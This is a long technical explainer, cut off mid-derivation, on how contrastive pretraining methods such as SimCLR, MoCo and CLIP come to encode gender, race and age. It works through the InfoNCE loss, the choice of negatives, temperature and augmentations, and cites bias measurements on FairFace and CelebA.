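# How contrastive pretraining comes to encode gender, race and other sensitive attributes

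## What contrastive pretraining does, and what it means to encode a sensitive attribute

Contrastive pretraining trains a neural network on a large collection of images, or of images with captions, before anyone has chosen a specific task for it. The network is an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. Training adjusts the encoder until items that belong together get similar embeddings and unrelated items get dissimilar ones. Nobody has to label the images. Engineers then build on the finished encoder, using it for image search, for classification, or as the part of a chatbot that processes pictures.

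Many of the images show people, and a photograph of a person contains clues to sensitive attributes such as gender, race and age. Most datasets label these attributes using an annotator's judgment or a classifier's prediction, not the person's own account. Saying that an encoder "encodes gender" can mean at least three different things, each tested differently, and not all of them are harmful.

### A batch of four photographs

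Suppose a batch holds four photographs: a woman in scrubs in a hospital corridor, a man in scrubs in a similar corridor, a girl on a beach, and an old man in a garden. Real batches hold hundreds or thousands. SimCLR, the simplest method to follow, makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*). The alterations are called augmentations, and the eight resulting copies are called views.

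If one view of the woman in scrubs is the anchor, the other view of the same photograph is its positive. The remaining six views, two for each of the other people, are its negatives only because they are in the same batch. With N photographs, each anchor has one positive and 2(N − 1) negatives. The largest batch Chen and colleagues tried had 8,192 photographs, which gives each anchor 16,382 negatives.

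To compare two embeddings u and v, SimCLR computes their cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. The similarities then go into the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can. For an anchor with embedding $z$, a positive $z^{+}$ and K negatives $z_k^{-}$, the InfoNCE loss is

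$$
\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k^{-})/\tau)}
$$

The numerator grows as the anchor and its positive become more similar. The denominator sums the same quantity over the positive and all the negatives, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of picking the positive from among them. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. Taking the negative logarithm makes the loss zero when that probability is 1 and very large when it is close to 0. In practice, training lowers the average loss over all anchors in the batch both by pulling positives closer to their anchors and by pushing negatives away.

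The remaining term is τ, the temperature, whose effect can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.8 with its positive, 0.6 with both views of the man in the other corridor, and 0.1 with the four views from the beach and the garden. The man's two views make up 58% of the negatives' total at τ = 0.5 and 99% at τ = 0.1. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that the push on each negative is proportional to its share of the denominator. At the lower temperature, nearly all the pushing therefore goes into separating two people in scrubs, and gender is one of the few things on which those two pictures differ.

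*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the name InfoNCE and worked out what a perfectly trained model would compute. Its score for a candidate would be proportional to the candidate's probability given its partner, divided by its probability in the data at large. The model therefore learns which things go together more often than chance in the training set. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, the amount one item reveals about another, although many accounts describe it as a measure of that quantity. They argue that its benefit for representation learning comes from the ratios. A low loss, then, does not measure how much an embedding holds about gender or anything else, so researchers have to test for that separately.

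SimCLR applies the loss to the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder and discards that network after training. This matters for such tests because the embedding that people later use and probe for bias is the encoder's own output, to which the loss was not directly applied.

### Who counts as a match

The formula doesn't specify what makes two items a pair, and methods differ on this. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, also take two altered views of one image as the positive pair. Their method, MoCo, draws its negatives from a queue of embeddings from earlier batches, so the photograph of the woman in scrubs is compared with photographs that are no longer in the current batch. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the stored embeddings, which keeps old and new ones comparable.

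*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) treats every item that shares the anchor's label as a positive. If the label is "wears scrubs", the two views of the man in the corridor become positives alongside the anchor's twin. The anchor now has three positives and four negatives, and training pulls the woman and the man together where SimCLR would have pushed them apart. The loss takes the log of the fraction for each positive, with all seven other views in the denominator, and averages the results.

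In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One encoder handles images, a second handles text, and both produce embeddings in a shared space. A batch of N image-caption pairs allows N² pairings, of which N² − N are wrong, so four photographs and their captions give twelve wrong pairings. CLIP computes one loss for picking the right caption for each image and another for picking the right image for each caption, then averages the two. Its batches held 32,768 pairs, so each had more than a billion wrong pairings. The only augmentation is a random square crop, so an image and its matching caption mostly share what the caption mentions.

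Contrastive training treats every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong, even if another caption also fits. "Nurse on the night shift" might fit two corridor photographs in the same batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* that this assumption is noisy. Their model, SigLIP, doesn't compare all the captions in a batch against each other, but instead classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not, using a sigmoid function. SimSiam, introduced by Chen and He (2020) in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, uses no negatives (mismatched examples). It trains the encoder to give two views of the same image similar embeddings, and blocks the training signal through one view so that the encoder does not collapse into giving every image the same embedding. SimSiam is therefore a useful comparison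 for studying what negatives contribute.

### Where these encoders work in 2026

According to *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026), contrastive losses still dominate image-text pretraining, while image-only pretraining has largely moved to methods without negatives. Evidence about image-only models such as SimCLR and MoCo is therefore more relevant to how the mechanism works than to the encoders people now deploy, and evidence about CLIP and SigLIP is relevant to both. The paper's own image-text method, which uses no negatives, beat contrastive baselines at answering questions about images, but at the larger of the two training scales tested, it trailed them in zero-shot classification.

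The encoder is also increasingly used as a frozen front end for a language model, meaning that engineers leave its weights unchanged and train the parts around it. For *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such systems from 70 vision encoders and three language models. They point out that the encoder determines what visual information the language model receives. Other uses are closer to the original one. *MultiHaystack* (2026) tests CLIP and its relatives for searching images, videos and documents, and *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tests frozen encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, for detecting faked faces in front of a camera.

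Zero-shot classification and most probes use a single embedding for the whole image, whereas a language model usually receives a grid of embeddings, one for each patch. A bias in the whole-image embedding probably also appears in some form in the patch embeddings, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

### Readable, entangled, poorly separated

An attribute is readable when a simple classifier can recover it from the embedding. The standard test is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled images, and fit a linear classifier to them (a weighted sum of the numbers and a cut-off). They then check its accuracy on images it was not fitted to. Radford and colleagues did this with CLIP and FairFace, a dataset of face photographs sorted into two genders and seven races and intended to be balanced across them. The probe got gender right for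 96.5% of faces in the White category and 97.7% of the others. The figures were about 93% for race and about 63% for age, which was divided into finer brackets.

A probe can score well on gender by detecting hair length or clothing if these correlate with gender in the photographs, so a high score does not establish that the probe has detected gender itself. Such features are sensitive correlates, and for many purposes using them has the same effect as using the attribute.

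CLIP can also be tested without fitting a probe. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a short text for each possible answer ("A photo of a doctor."), and the model picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. On FairFace, this method classifies gender about as accurately as the probe, but it classifies race correctly for only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 93.4% for the probe. The embeddings contained the information, but the candidate texts were a poor way to extract it, so a low zero-shot score doesn't prove that an attribute is missing.

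An attribute is entangled with another concept when that concept's position in the embedding space shifts with the attribute. A toy example shows how this differs from readability. Suppose two pictures show a woman and a man, both in scrubs. The first coordinate of each image embedding represents perceived gender, +0.5 for the woman and −0.5 for the man, and the second represents nursing, 0.8 for both. If the text embedding for "nurse" is (0, 1), its similarity to both pictures is 0.8. If it is tilted slightly towards the first coordinate, to (0.3, 0.95), its similarity is 0.91 to the woman and 0.61 to the man. A linear probe would read gender equally well in both cases, because the image embeddings are the same.

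One way to measure a model's gender bias is to compare the average similarity score for a word such as "nurse" over images of women with the average over images of men. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a version of this for occupations. They give CLIP the name of an occupation and an empty text as the two options, then compare the average probabilities for perceived men and perceived women. They also show that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace images and a list of labels that mixed race-and-gender categories with words such as "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

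Numbers like these depend on the candidate labels and the pictures. When Radford and colleagues added "child" to the list of labels, the share of three-to-nine-year-olds who got a crime-related or animal label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. If the women in a test set mostly stand in hospitals and the men mostly don't, a higher "nurse" score for women is partly correct, so photographs matched for setting are better evidence.

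An encoder may sort images of a group that is common in its training data into tight, distinct clusters but scatter images of a rarer group near the wrong cluster, so that the rarer group is misclassified more often. Average accuracy can easily hide this difference. If a classifier is right on 96% of 950 test faces from a dominant group and on 60% of 50 faces from a minority group, its overall accuracy is 94.2%. The remedy is to report accuracy for each group, or at least for the group where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy).

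*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs. Classifiers predicted whether a face carried the label "attractive", and the paper measured how much the rate of each answer differed between men and women whose faces had the same true label. With supervised contrastive pretraining, the gap was 30.5 percentage points and overall accuracy was 80.5%. An ordinary classifier, with no contrastive training, had a gap of 27.8 points, so contrastive learning is unlikely to account for the whole gap. In a plot of the contrastive embeddings, the smaller groups lay closer to the opposite class than the larger ones did, although a two-dimensional plot of a 256-dimensional space is at best suggestive.

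Real cases can fall under more than one heading. In the FairFace experiment, CLIP gave a non-human label (such as "animal" or "gorilla") to about 14% of the Black faces and to under 8% of the faces in every other race category. This is both a difference in error rates between groups and a case of a concept becoming associated with a group.

### Why a readable attribute is not yet an unfair decision

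Park and colleagues regard sensitive information in an embedding as a principal cause of unfairness, because a later classifier can base its decisions on it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider total blindness to the attribute undesirable in a model like CLIP, which could then fail to tell a caption about a father from one about a mother. Both views are reasonable for the systems each group has in mind. A classifier that only has to detect bags under the eyes doesn't need information about gender, but a search engine needs it to find pictures of grandmothers.

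If a probe can read gender from an embedding, the next component may be able to use it too. Whether a decision changes with gender depends on what that component does with that part of the embedding, and a classifier that gives it zero weight will decide the same way for men and women who are otherwise alike. The probe doesn't measure that weight, so someone has to examine the decisions themselves. Even equal accuracy across groups would not rule out unequal harm. Radford and colleagues point out that a company could cite better performance on under-represented groups to justify deploying facial recognition, and then deploy it in ways that harm some groups more than others.

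### What the absence of labels leaves in place

Contrastive pretraining can learn human categories without class labels because people choose the images and, for models like CLIP, write the captions. He and colleagues trained one version of MoCo on a billion Instagram photographs from about 1,500 hashtags, with an unbalanced distribution. Radford and colleagues gathered CLIP's data by searching for 500,000 queries, starting from words that appear at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The captions in that data act as labels that nobody checked. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learned many social biases from its unfiltered image-caption pairs.

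Park and colleagues tested image-only training directly by repeating the "attractive" experiment with SimCLR, which uses neither captions nor class labels in pretraining. The gap between men and women was 29.4 ± 2.5 points, indistinguishable from the 30.5 points found when pretraining used labels. However, they used labels to fit the classifier on top, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gap was already in the embedding.

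## How negatives reward features that tell people apart

A contrastive encoder trained on unlabelled photographs has to tell pictures of people apart. Perceived gender is one way they differ, so the encoder can learn to represent it without gender labels. The InfoNCE formula is enough to work out how much such a difference can lower the loss, and when it has little effect.

### Where the push lands

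Training moves each similarity up or down according to how steeply the loss changes with it. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, work out these slopes. If $s^{+}$ is the anchor's similarity to its positive, $s_j$ its similarity to negative j, and $P_j$ that negative's share of the denominator, then

$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = \frac{P_j}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^{+}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k} P_k
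$$

The pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives. Once no negative has a noticeable share of the denominator, the pull and the pushes fade out, and training on that anchor no longer changes the encoder.

In the same batch of four photographs, with the woman in scrubs as the anchor and a temperature of 0.1, her other view contributes 78% of the denominator, each view of the man in scrubs about 11%, and each of the four outdoor views less than 0.1%. The loss is 0.242. If the encoder lowers the similarity between the anchor and each of the man's two views from 0.6 to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.039. Lowering the similarity of all four outdoor views by the same 0.2 would only reduce the loss to 0.240.

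The calculation is the same whichever feature lowered the man's similarity. A beard, shorter hair or a different badge could each have lowered it, as long as the feature looks the same in both views of a photograph and differs between the two people. The formula doesn't treat gender differently from other features, but gender comes with many visible cues of this kind.

### What a group feature is worth

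Now take a large batch, and suppose the encoder gains a feature that perfectly marks a group, such as the people whom annotators perceive as women. Let p be the group's share of the data. For an anchor in the group, the feature takes everyone outside it out of contention, which leaves a fraction p of the negatives' total (assuming that insiders and outsiders were equally similar to the anchor beforehand). If R is the negatives' total divided by the positive's term, the loss falls from ln(1 + R) to ln(1 + pR), a saving of

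$$
\ln\frac{1+R}{1+pR}
$$

When R is large, this approaches −ln p. At the start of training, when all similarities are about equal, R is the number of negatives, so with 16,382 of them the approximation is very close. The illustrative figures below are upper limits derived from the formula, not measurements.

| Shares of the two groups | Saving for a majority anchor | Saving for a minority anchor | Average saving |
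|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.056 |

Balancing the groups therefore doesn't remove the incentive to encode gender. With two groups, an even split maximizes the average reduction in loss from encoding it. With an uneven split, minority anchors benefit more because far more of their negatives come from outside their group. But a feature that marks the group doesn't help distinguish its members from one another, so minority faces can still end up poorly separated.

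### When the saving shrinks

The reduction in loss depends on three conditions. First, the feature has to survive augmentation. If cropping removes a cue from one view, the feature separates the two views of the same image as well as separating that image from the negatives.

Second, other features must not already separate the negatives. If they do, R is small and the new feature can reduce the loss only slightly. At R = 0.01, a perfect marker for half the data reduces it by only 0.005. In an extreme example, *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) put a different watermark in the corner of every image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained SimCLR on the result. The loss quickly dropped to almost zero because the watermark alone was enough to match the two views of an image. Without watermarks, the loss fell much more slowly.

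In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) tested the same condition on a model that puts audio clips and captions in one embedding space. Training on a large amount of spoken-word data raised the model's accuracy at recognising keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in a voice from 34.8% to 21.1%. Adding 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter did not change emotion recognition. If a caption mentions a man yelling near some ducks, the model can find the matching clip from the ducks alone, without encoding the yelling.

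Tonmoy then kept the same clips but replaced their 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the tone of voice. Emotion recognition rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs. The amount of audio can't explain the gain, because the clips were the same. Filling each batch with clips from similar scenes had not helped, apparently because the original captions still differed in small details. Tonmoy concedes that the new captions work much like class labels, and on a second benchmark, with improvised speech, the gain was only about two percentage points. If images behave the same way, training should reward an encoder more for using gender when the portraits are all taken against a plain wall than when they are taken in different places.

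Third, the embedding must have room for the feature. Cosine similarity ignores length, so we can give every embedding length 1. Suppose one coordinate marks the group and takes up a tenth of the squared length. Similarity to members of the same group then rises by 0.1, similarity to everyone else falls by 0.1, and all other differences shrink by a tenth. This makes an outsider's term about 1.5 times smaller than an insider's at a temperature of 0.5, and 7.4 times smaller at 0.1. At a low temperature, a group feature can therefore greatly reduce outsiders' terms while taking up little of the embedding, although any further features still have to share the remaining space.

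### Equally good encoders, with and without a feature

A trained encoder may not encode a feature, even one that could lower the loss. Robinson and colleagues say that an encoder suppresses a feature if the embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and distinguishes it if different values give embeddings in separate regions. Their Proposition 1 assumes that images are built from several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and that the loss uses unlimited negatives. Then, for any one of these features, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss.

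With unlimited negatives, the loss is lowest when the two views of each image coincide and the images spread evenly over the sphere of possible embeddings. An encoder that outputs only the first feature meets both requirements, and so does one that outputs only the second. Wang and Liu also point out that the loss stays the same if two images swap places in the embedding space, along with their altered copies. The loss is therefore the same whether a hospital worker is placed next to the other hospital worker or next to the girl on the beach.

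This is consistent with the −ln p reduction in loss, which applies while many negatives are still easy to confuse with the positive. By the time an encoder reaches the optimum, other features may already separate them. The proposition also doesn't apply directly to gender, because most datasets record gender with only two values and it isn't independent of hair length, clothing or setting.

Robinson and colleagues also tested whether an encoder with a lower loss can have a worse embedding in practice. In the Trifeature dataset, each image has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings and fitted a linear probe for each feature. When an encoder had a lower loss, its probes tended to be more accurate for colour and less accurate for shape and texture. In STL-digits, each image has copies of a handwritten digit over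 a photograph of an object. Across seven encoders, those with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse.

These correlations come from only seven encoders, and the settings varied along with the loss, so they don't prove that lowering the loss caused the damage. They do support the earlier point that a low loss doesn't measure what an embedding contains.

### Which features win

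Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested how features compete by putting two handwritten digits on a canvas, keeping one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarging the other. When both were the same size, a linear probe on SimCLR's embeddings recognised the small digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 × 80, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, barely above the 16.5% of an untrained network, while accuracy on the large one was 99.4%. A network trained with labels still recognised the small digit 99.0% of the time.

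In another test, each image was given a random number that stayed the same in both views. Fewer than 15 bits were enough to stop SimCLR from using the CIFAR-10 pictures at all. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one match out of 16,383 takes about 14 bits. Perceived gender, recorded as two equal groups, supplies at most one bit. It can't identify the match by itself, as a random number or a watermark can, so I expect the model to use it alongside other features rather than in place of them.

 

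That is an inference from the arithmetic, and Chen, Luo and Li caution that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. In a preliminary test, they also found suppression in BYOL, a method without negatives, so negatives are not the only cause.

Methods that share the InfoNCE loss can still differ widely in how well they encode the same feature. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained SimCLR and MoCo-v2, a later version of MoCo, on images that combined a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit. A probe identified the photograph's class 10% of the time from SimCLR's embeddings, no better than guessing among the ten classes, and 77% of the time from MoCo-v2's. For the shapes in Trifeature, the probe's accuracy was 44% with SimCLR and 85% with MoCo-v2.

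In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) suggest that when several encoders reach the same loss, simplicity bias determines which one training finds. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights, to find simple solutions. They analyse a linear model whose embedding is too small to hold every feature. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most across the data. It drops a useful feature that varies less, even though another encoder with an equally low loss keeps it.

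Giving the encoder more capacity helps in some cases. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to the images of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 20 broad classes, and trained networks of different widths. Accuracy on the broad classes rose from 23.5% with the narrowest network to 57.4% with the widest, though a wider network would probably have done better even without the added bit. They also prove that more capacity doesn't help when each image has its own irrelevant feature and the augmentations disturb that feature less than the useful one.

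These proofs assume balanced data and use a related loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE. For a two-valued attribute, their measure leads to the same conclusion as the saving of −ln p. A feature coded +1 for one group and −1 for the other has a variance of 1 when the groups are equal and 0.36 when they are split 90 to 10, so the model is more likely to keep the feature when the groups are balanced.

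Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, attribute missing features more to the optimisation process. They prove that training can stall at a point where the encoder uses only some of its dimensions, with a loss very close to the best achievable. Better optimisation might then recover the missing features. Robinson and colleagues' proposition implies that it might not, because even a perfect optimum can lack them. Both explanations can be true, and under either one an encoder could keep one human attribute and lose another.

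### Temperature and hard negatives

A low temperature concentrates the push on the anchor's nearest negatives, but a real batch has far more distant ones. Suppose an anchor has 10 negatives at a similarity of 0.6 and 16,000 at 0.1. The 10 close ones receive 0.2% of the total push at a temperature of 0.5, 8% at 0.1 and 93% at 0.05. In *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data*, Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues (2023) show that the encoder can keep lowering the loss at a high temperature with easy patterns that separate large groups, while at a low one it gains more from details that separate near-duplicates.

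Robinson and colleagues found this trade-off on Trifeature. At high temperatures their encoders represented colour well and shape and texture badly, and at low temperatures the reverse was true. Colour is so easy to extract that a probe can read it from an untrained network. Sampling harder negatives, which are more similar to the anchor, had much the same effect as lowering the temperature. They avoided the trade-off by adding a second copy of the loss that lowers the positive's similarity and raises the negatives' by a fixed amount. With this addition, probes improved on all three features at each of the three temperatures tested.

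Intermediate temperatures work better for general use than very low or very high ones. On CIFAR-100, Wang and Liu measured an accuracy of 51.8% at a temperature of 0.07, 56.4% at 0.3 and 48.3% at 1.0. The average similarity between images of the same class rose from 0.10 at the lowest temperature to 0.34 at the highest, so the lowest temperature spread images of the same class farthest apart.

Either a high or a low temperature could encourage a model to encode gender, so no setting reliably keeps it out. A high temperature favours easy patterns that split a batch into large groups, and long hair or a dress may be one of these. A low temperature favours finer distinctions, such as the difference in gender between the two people in scrubs.

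Jang and Wang, in *Difficulty-based Sampling for Debiased Contrastive Representation Learning*, connect hard negatives with bias in the data. If most birds in a dataset appear against the sky, a bird on water is easy to confuse with a frog on water, so it becomes a hard negative for the frog. They show that a loss that pushes harder on more distant negatives, and so concentrates on easy ones, amplifies this bias. This seems to imply that training should focus more on hard negatives.

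Whether that would weaken the encoding of gender depends on which features the encoder already uses. If it separates people mainly by setting, the hardest negatives share the anchor's setting, and gender helps tell them apart. If it separates them mainly by gender, the hardest negatives share the anchor's gender, and training rewards other features instead. Zhang and colleagues exploit this shift. They cluster the images by what a first encoder has learned, train the next encoder with negatives only from the anchor's own cluster, and join the embeddings from all stages. Applied to CLIP, the method raised average accuracy from 20.0% to 32.6% on a test of visual details such as which way an animal is facing.

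### From colours and digits to people

Nearly all of these experiments use colours, digits, everyday objects or sounds. That negatives lead an encoder to represent gender or race for the same reasons is an inference, supported by the fact that the formula for the gradient is the same whatever the pictures show. But the experimenters built features that vary independently and can be adjusted one at a time, whereas gender, age, clothing and setting are correlated in photographs. Faces also take up different amounts of the picture, and the two-digit experiment suggests that their size could matter a great deal.

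Li and colleagues come closest to testing the inference on people. They report that contrastive methods trained on FairFace concentrate on ethnicity and partly ignore age and gender. The number of categories could partly explain this result. A feature that perfectly identified seven equally common race categories could reduce the loss by up to 1.946 nats, compared with 0.693 for two genders. But FairFace also divides age into several brackets, so how easily the network can extract each attribute from a face must matter too.

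Papers differ on what it means for an encoder to ignore, or suppress, a feature. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as suppressed if no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers reproduces it exactly. This is a much weaker condition than Robinson and colleagues' definition, under which the embedding holds no trace of the feature. An encoder can suppress gender in Wu and colleagues' sense while a more flexible classifier, or the language model attached to the encoder, still recovers gender from the embedding.

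## How augmentations decide which attributes survive

Training with negatives leads an encoder to use any feature that tells people apart and stays the same in both views of a photograph. The augmentations determine which features stay the same. The encoder gives less weight to features that cropping or recolouring changes. Features that the augmentations don't change remain useful for telling people apart, and in a photograph of a face these usually include perceived gender, age and race.

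### A face, cropped and recoloured

*The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) lists typical ranges for these alterations. Each crop covers between 8% and 100% of the image's area, with every size equally likely, so about 46% of crops keep less than half of the image. Brightness and contrast change by up to 40% in either direction, saturation by up to 20%, and hue by up to a tenth of the colour wheel. Some views also lose all their colour.

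Cropping may weaken the encoding of a single sensitive correlate, such as hair length, while increasing the reward for encoding perceived gender, which can be inferred from many such correlates. For example, in a close-up of a woman with long hair and lipstick, one crop might show her hair and forehead, and the other her mouth and chin. An encoder that relies on hair length can't match the two crops, because the second contains no hair. Perceived gender is more useful for matching them because the hair suggests a woman in one crop and the lipstick does in the other. The claim about cropping is an inference from how crops work, and it assumes that the encoder can learn to combine the cues.

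Colour changes affect a person's hair and skin tone more than the shape of their face. A hue shift can turn blond hair orange, so the exact hue becomes unreliable. But a brightness change multiplies every pixel by the same number, so the ratio of skin brightness to shirt brightness stays the same. A contrast change alters that ratio, though it usually leaves the lighter of the two lighter. Even a grey picture shows wrinkles, a beard or the shape of a nose, so colour augmentation is unlikely to hide age, gender or race.

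A feature quickly becomes less useful for matching views of the same photograph as its error rate rises. Suppose an encoder outputs +1 for one group and −1 for another of the same size, and gets each view wrong independently with probability q. The product of its outputs for two views of one photograph averages (1 − 2q)², while the product for views of two unrelated photographs averages zero. The first average is 1 if the encoder is never wrong, 0.64 if it is wrong on 10% of views, and 0.25 if it is wrong on 25%.

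### Discounted, but still readable

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) measured how augmentations affect what an encoder preserves. They trained MoCo-v2 three times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without using its labels. They trained one encoder with only crops and horizontal flips, another with only colour changes, greyscale and blur, and a third with all of these. They then altered 1,000 images and compared the embeddings before and after. They also fitted simple models to the frozen embeddings for other tasks, including finding facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes.

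| Test | Crops and flips only | Colour changes and blur only | All augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after a hue shift | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Similarity after a rotation | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Share of variation in facial landmarks explained | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy at recognising flowers | 74% | 20% | 83% |

Changing an image's hue hardly affected the output of the encoder trained with colour changes. This encoder was no better at recognising flowers than an untrained network, which got 21% right. The encoder trained with crops and flips was worse than an untrained network at finding landmarks on that dataset (0.17 against 0.24). On CelebA faces, the three encoders' scores were much closer, at 0.49, 0.62 and 0.60.

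An augmentation's effects don't always match the attribute it changes. On one set of photographs of objects under moving spotlights, the encoder trained with crops and flips was less sensitive to the lighting than the one trained with colour changes. This may be because a crop and a spotlight both leave part of the object out of sight.

The augmentations did not erase the features they altered. In computer-generated scenes, Ericsson and Gouk could still explain 56% of the variation in an object's colour from the embeddings of the encoder trained with colour changes, compared with 93% for the one trained with crops and flips. For the background's colour, the figures were 88% and 100%. This is likely in part because the small extra network that engineers discard after training can drop information that the encoder retains. An augmentation that disguised gender might likewise make embeddings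 less sensitive to it but still let a probe detect it.

A model can also fail to learn a feature that survives augmentation. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. They paired each clip with a single image that shared only the features they chose. When the pair shared only the digit, a linear probe misidentified 16.8% of digits. When it shared the background as well, the error rose to 88.2%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The digit survived in both cases, but the background probably carried more information and was enough on its own to match the pairs.

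Colour can suppress other features in the same way. Chen and colleagues note that without colour augmentation, a picture's overall colour distribution suppresses the class of the object. According to *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), crops alone let a network learn some meaningful features but don't remove the colour features. Recolouring portraits could therefore make an encoder rely less on a red curtain and more on the person in front of it, including that person's apparent age or gender.

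### Who decides what counts as content

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, formalizes this idea. It divides the hidden factors behind an image into content, which augmentation leaves unchanged, and style, which augmentation may change, and proves that training isolates the content under certain assumptions. By this definition, perceived gender is content whenever the augmentations don't alter it, whether or not anyone wants the encoder to learn it.

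Which attributes an encoder should preserve depends on the task. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encoder trained to ignore colour, which may do badly at telling red cars from yellow ones. The paper's method builds several embedding spaces on a shared network, each sensitive to one augmentation and invariant to the rest. Combining the spaces worked best across the paper's tasks. The combination would also preserve more information about people, which would help image search but be a drawback for a classifier that should ignore gender.

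*Feature Dropout* (2022) proposes that augmentations work by occasionally removing an easy feature, which forces the encoder to learn others too. It disputes the view that they serve mainly to make an encoder ignore things. Engineers could make an encoder ignore hue completely by converting every image to grey, but they avoid this because many tasks need colour. Repeated cropping or darkening would eventually destroy the information that any task needs. The paper's proposal would explain why colour remained readable in the embeddings that Ericsson and Gouk tested. The two accounts partly agree about sensitive attributes. Ordinary crops and colour changes seldom remove every cue to a person's gender, so under either account they do little to stop an encoder from using it.

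Tian and colleagues point out that choosing the views plays a role similar to choosing training data and labels in supervised learning, and so can introduce bias even without labels.

### The augmentation graph

A photograph usually contains several features that survive augmentation. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an augmentation graph to work out which one an encoder will favour. Every possible view is a point in this graph, and the link between two views is weighted by the probability that two random augmentations of a randomly chosen photograph will produce that pair.

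Views of different photographs become connected when augmenting each photograph can produce the same view. For instance, a tight crop of a blond woman's cheek could look the same as a crop of a dark-haired woman's cheek. That shared view connects the other views of both photographs.

Their main example with people comes from CelebA, where the class to predict is whether the person has blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. A spurious attribute correlates with the class but shouldn't decide the answer. Spurious connectivity is the average strength of the links between groups that share the attribute but differ in class, such as blond women and dark-haired women. If these links are stronger than those between groups that share the class but differ in the attribute, such as blond women and blond men, the encoder will tend to arrange faces by gender first.

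Four groups of equal size are enough to derive this. Suppose an altered view can look as if it came from a different group. Let r be the weight within a group, s the weight between groups of the same gender with different hair, c the weight between groups with the same hair and different genders, and g the weight between groups that share neither. With the groups in the order blond women, blond men, dark-haired women and dark-haired men, the weights form the matrix

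$$
A = \begin{pmatrix} r & c & s & g \\ c & r & g & s \\ s & g & r & c \\ g & s & c & r \end{pmatrix}
$$

Write gender as the vector a = (1, −1, 1, −1) and hair colour as h = (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying either one by A only rescales it, which makes both of them eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are their eigenvalues:

$$
Aa = (r + s - c - g)\,a, \qquad Ah = (r - s + c - g)\,h
$$
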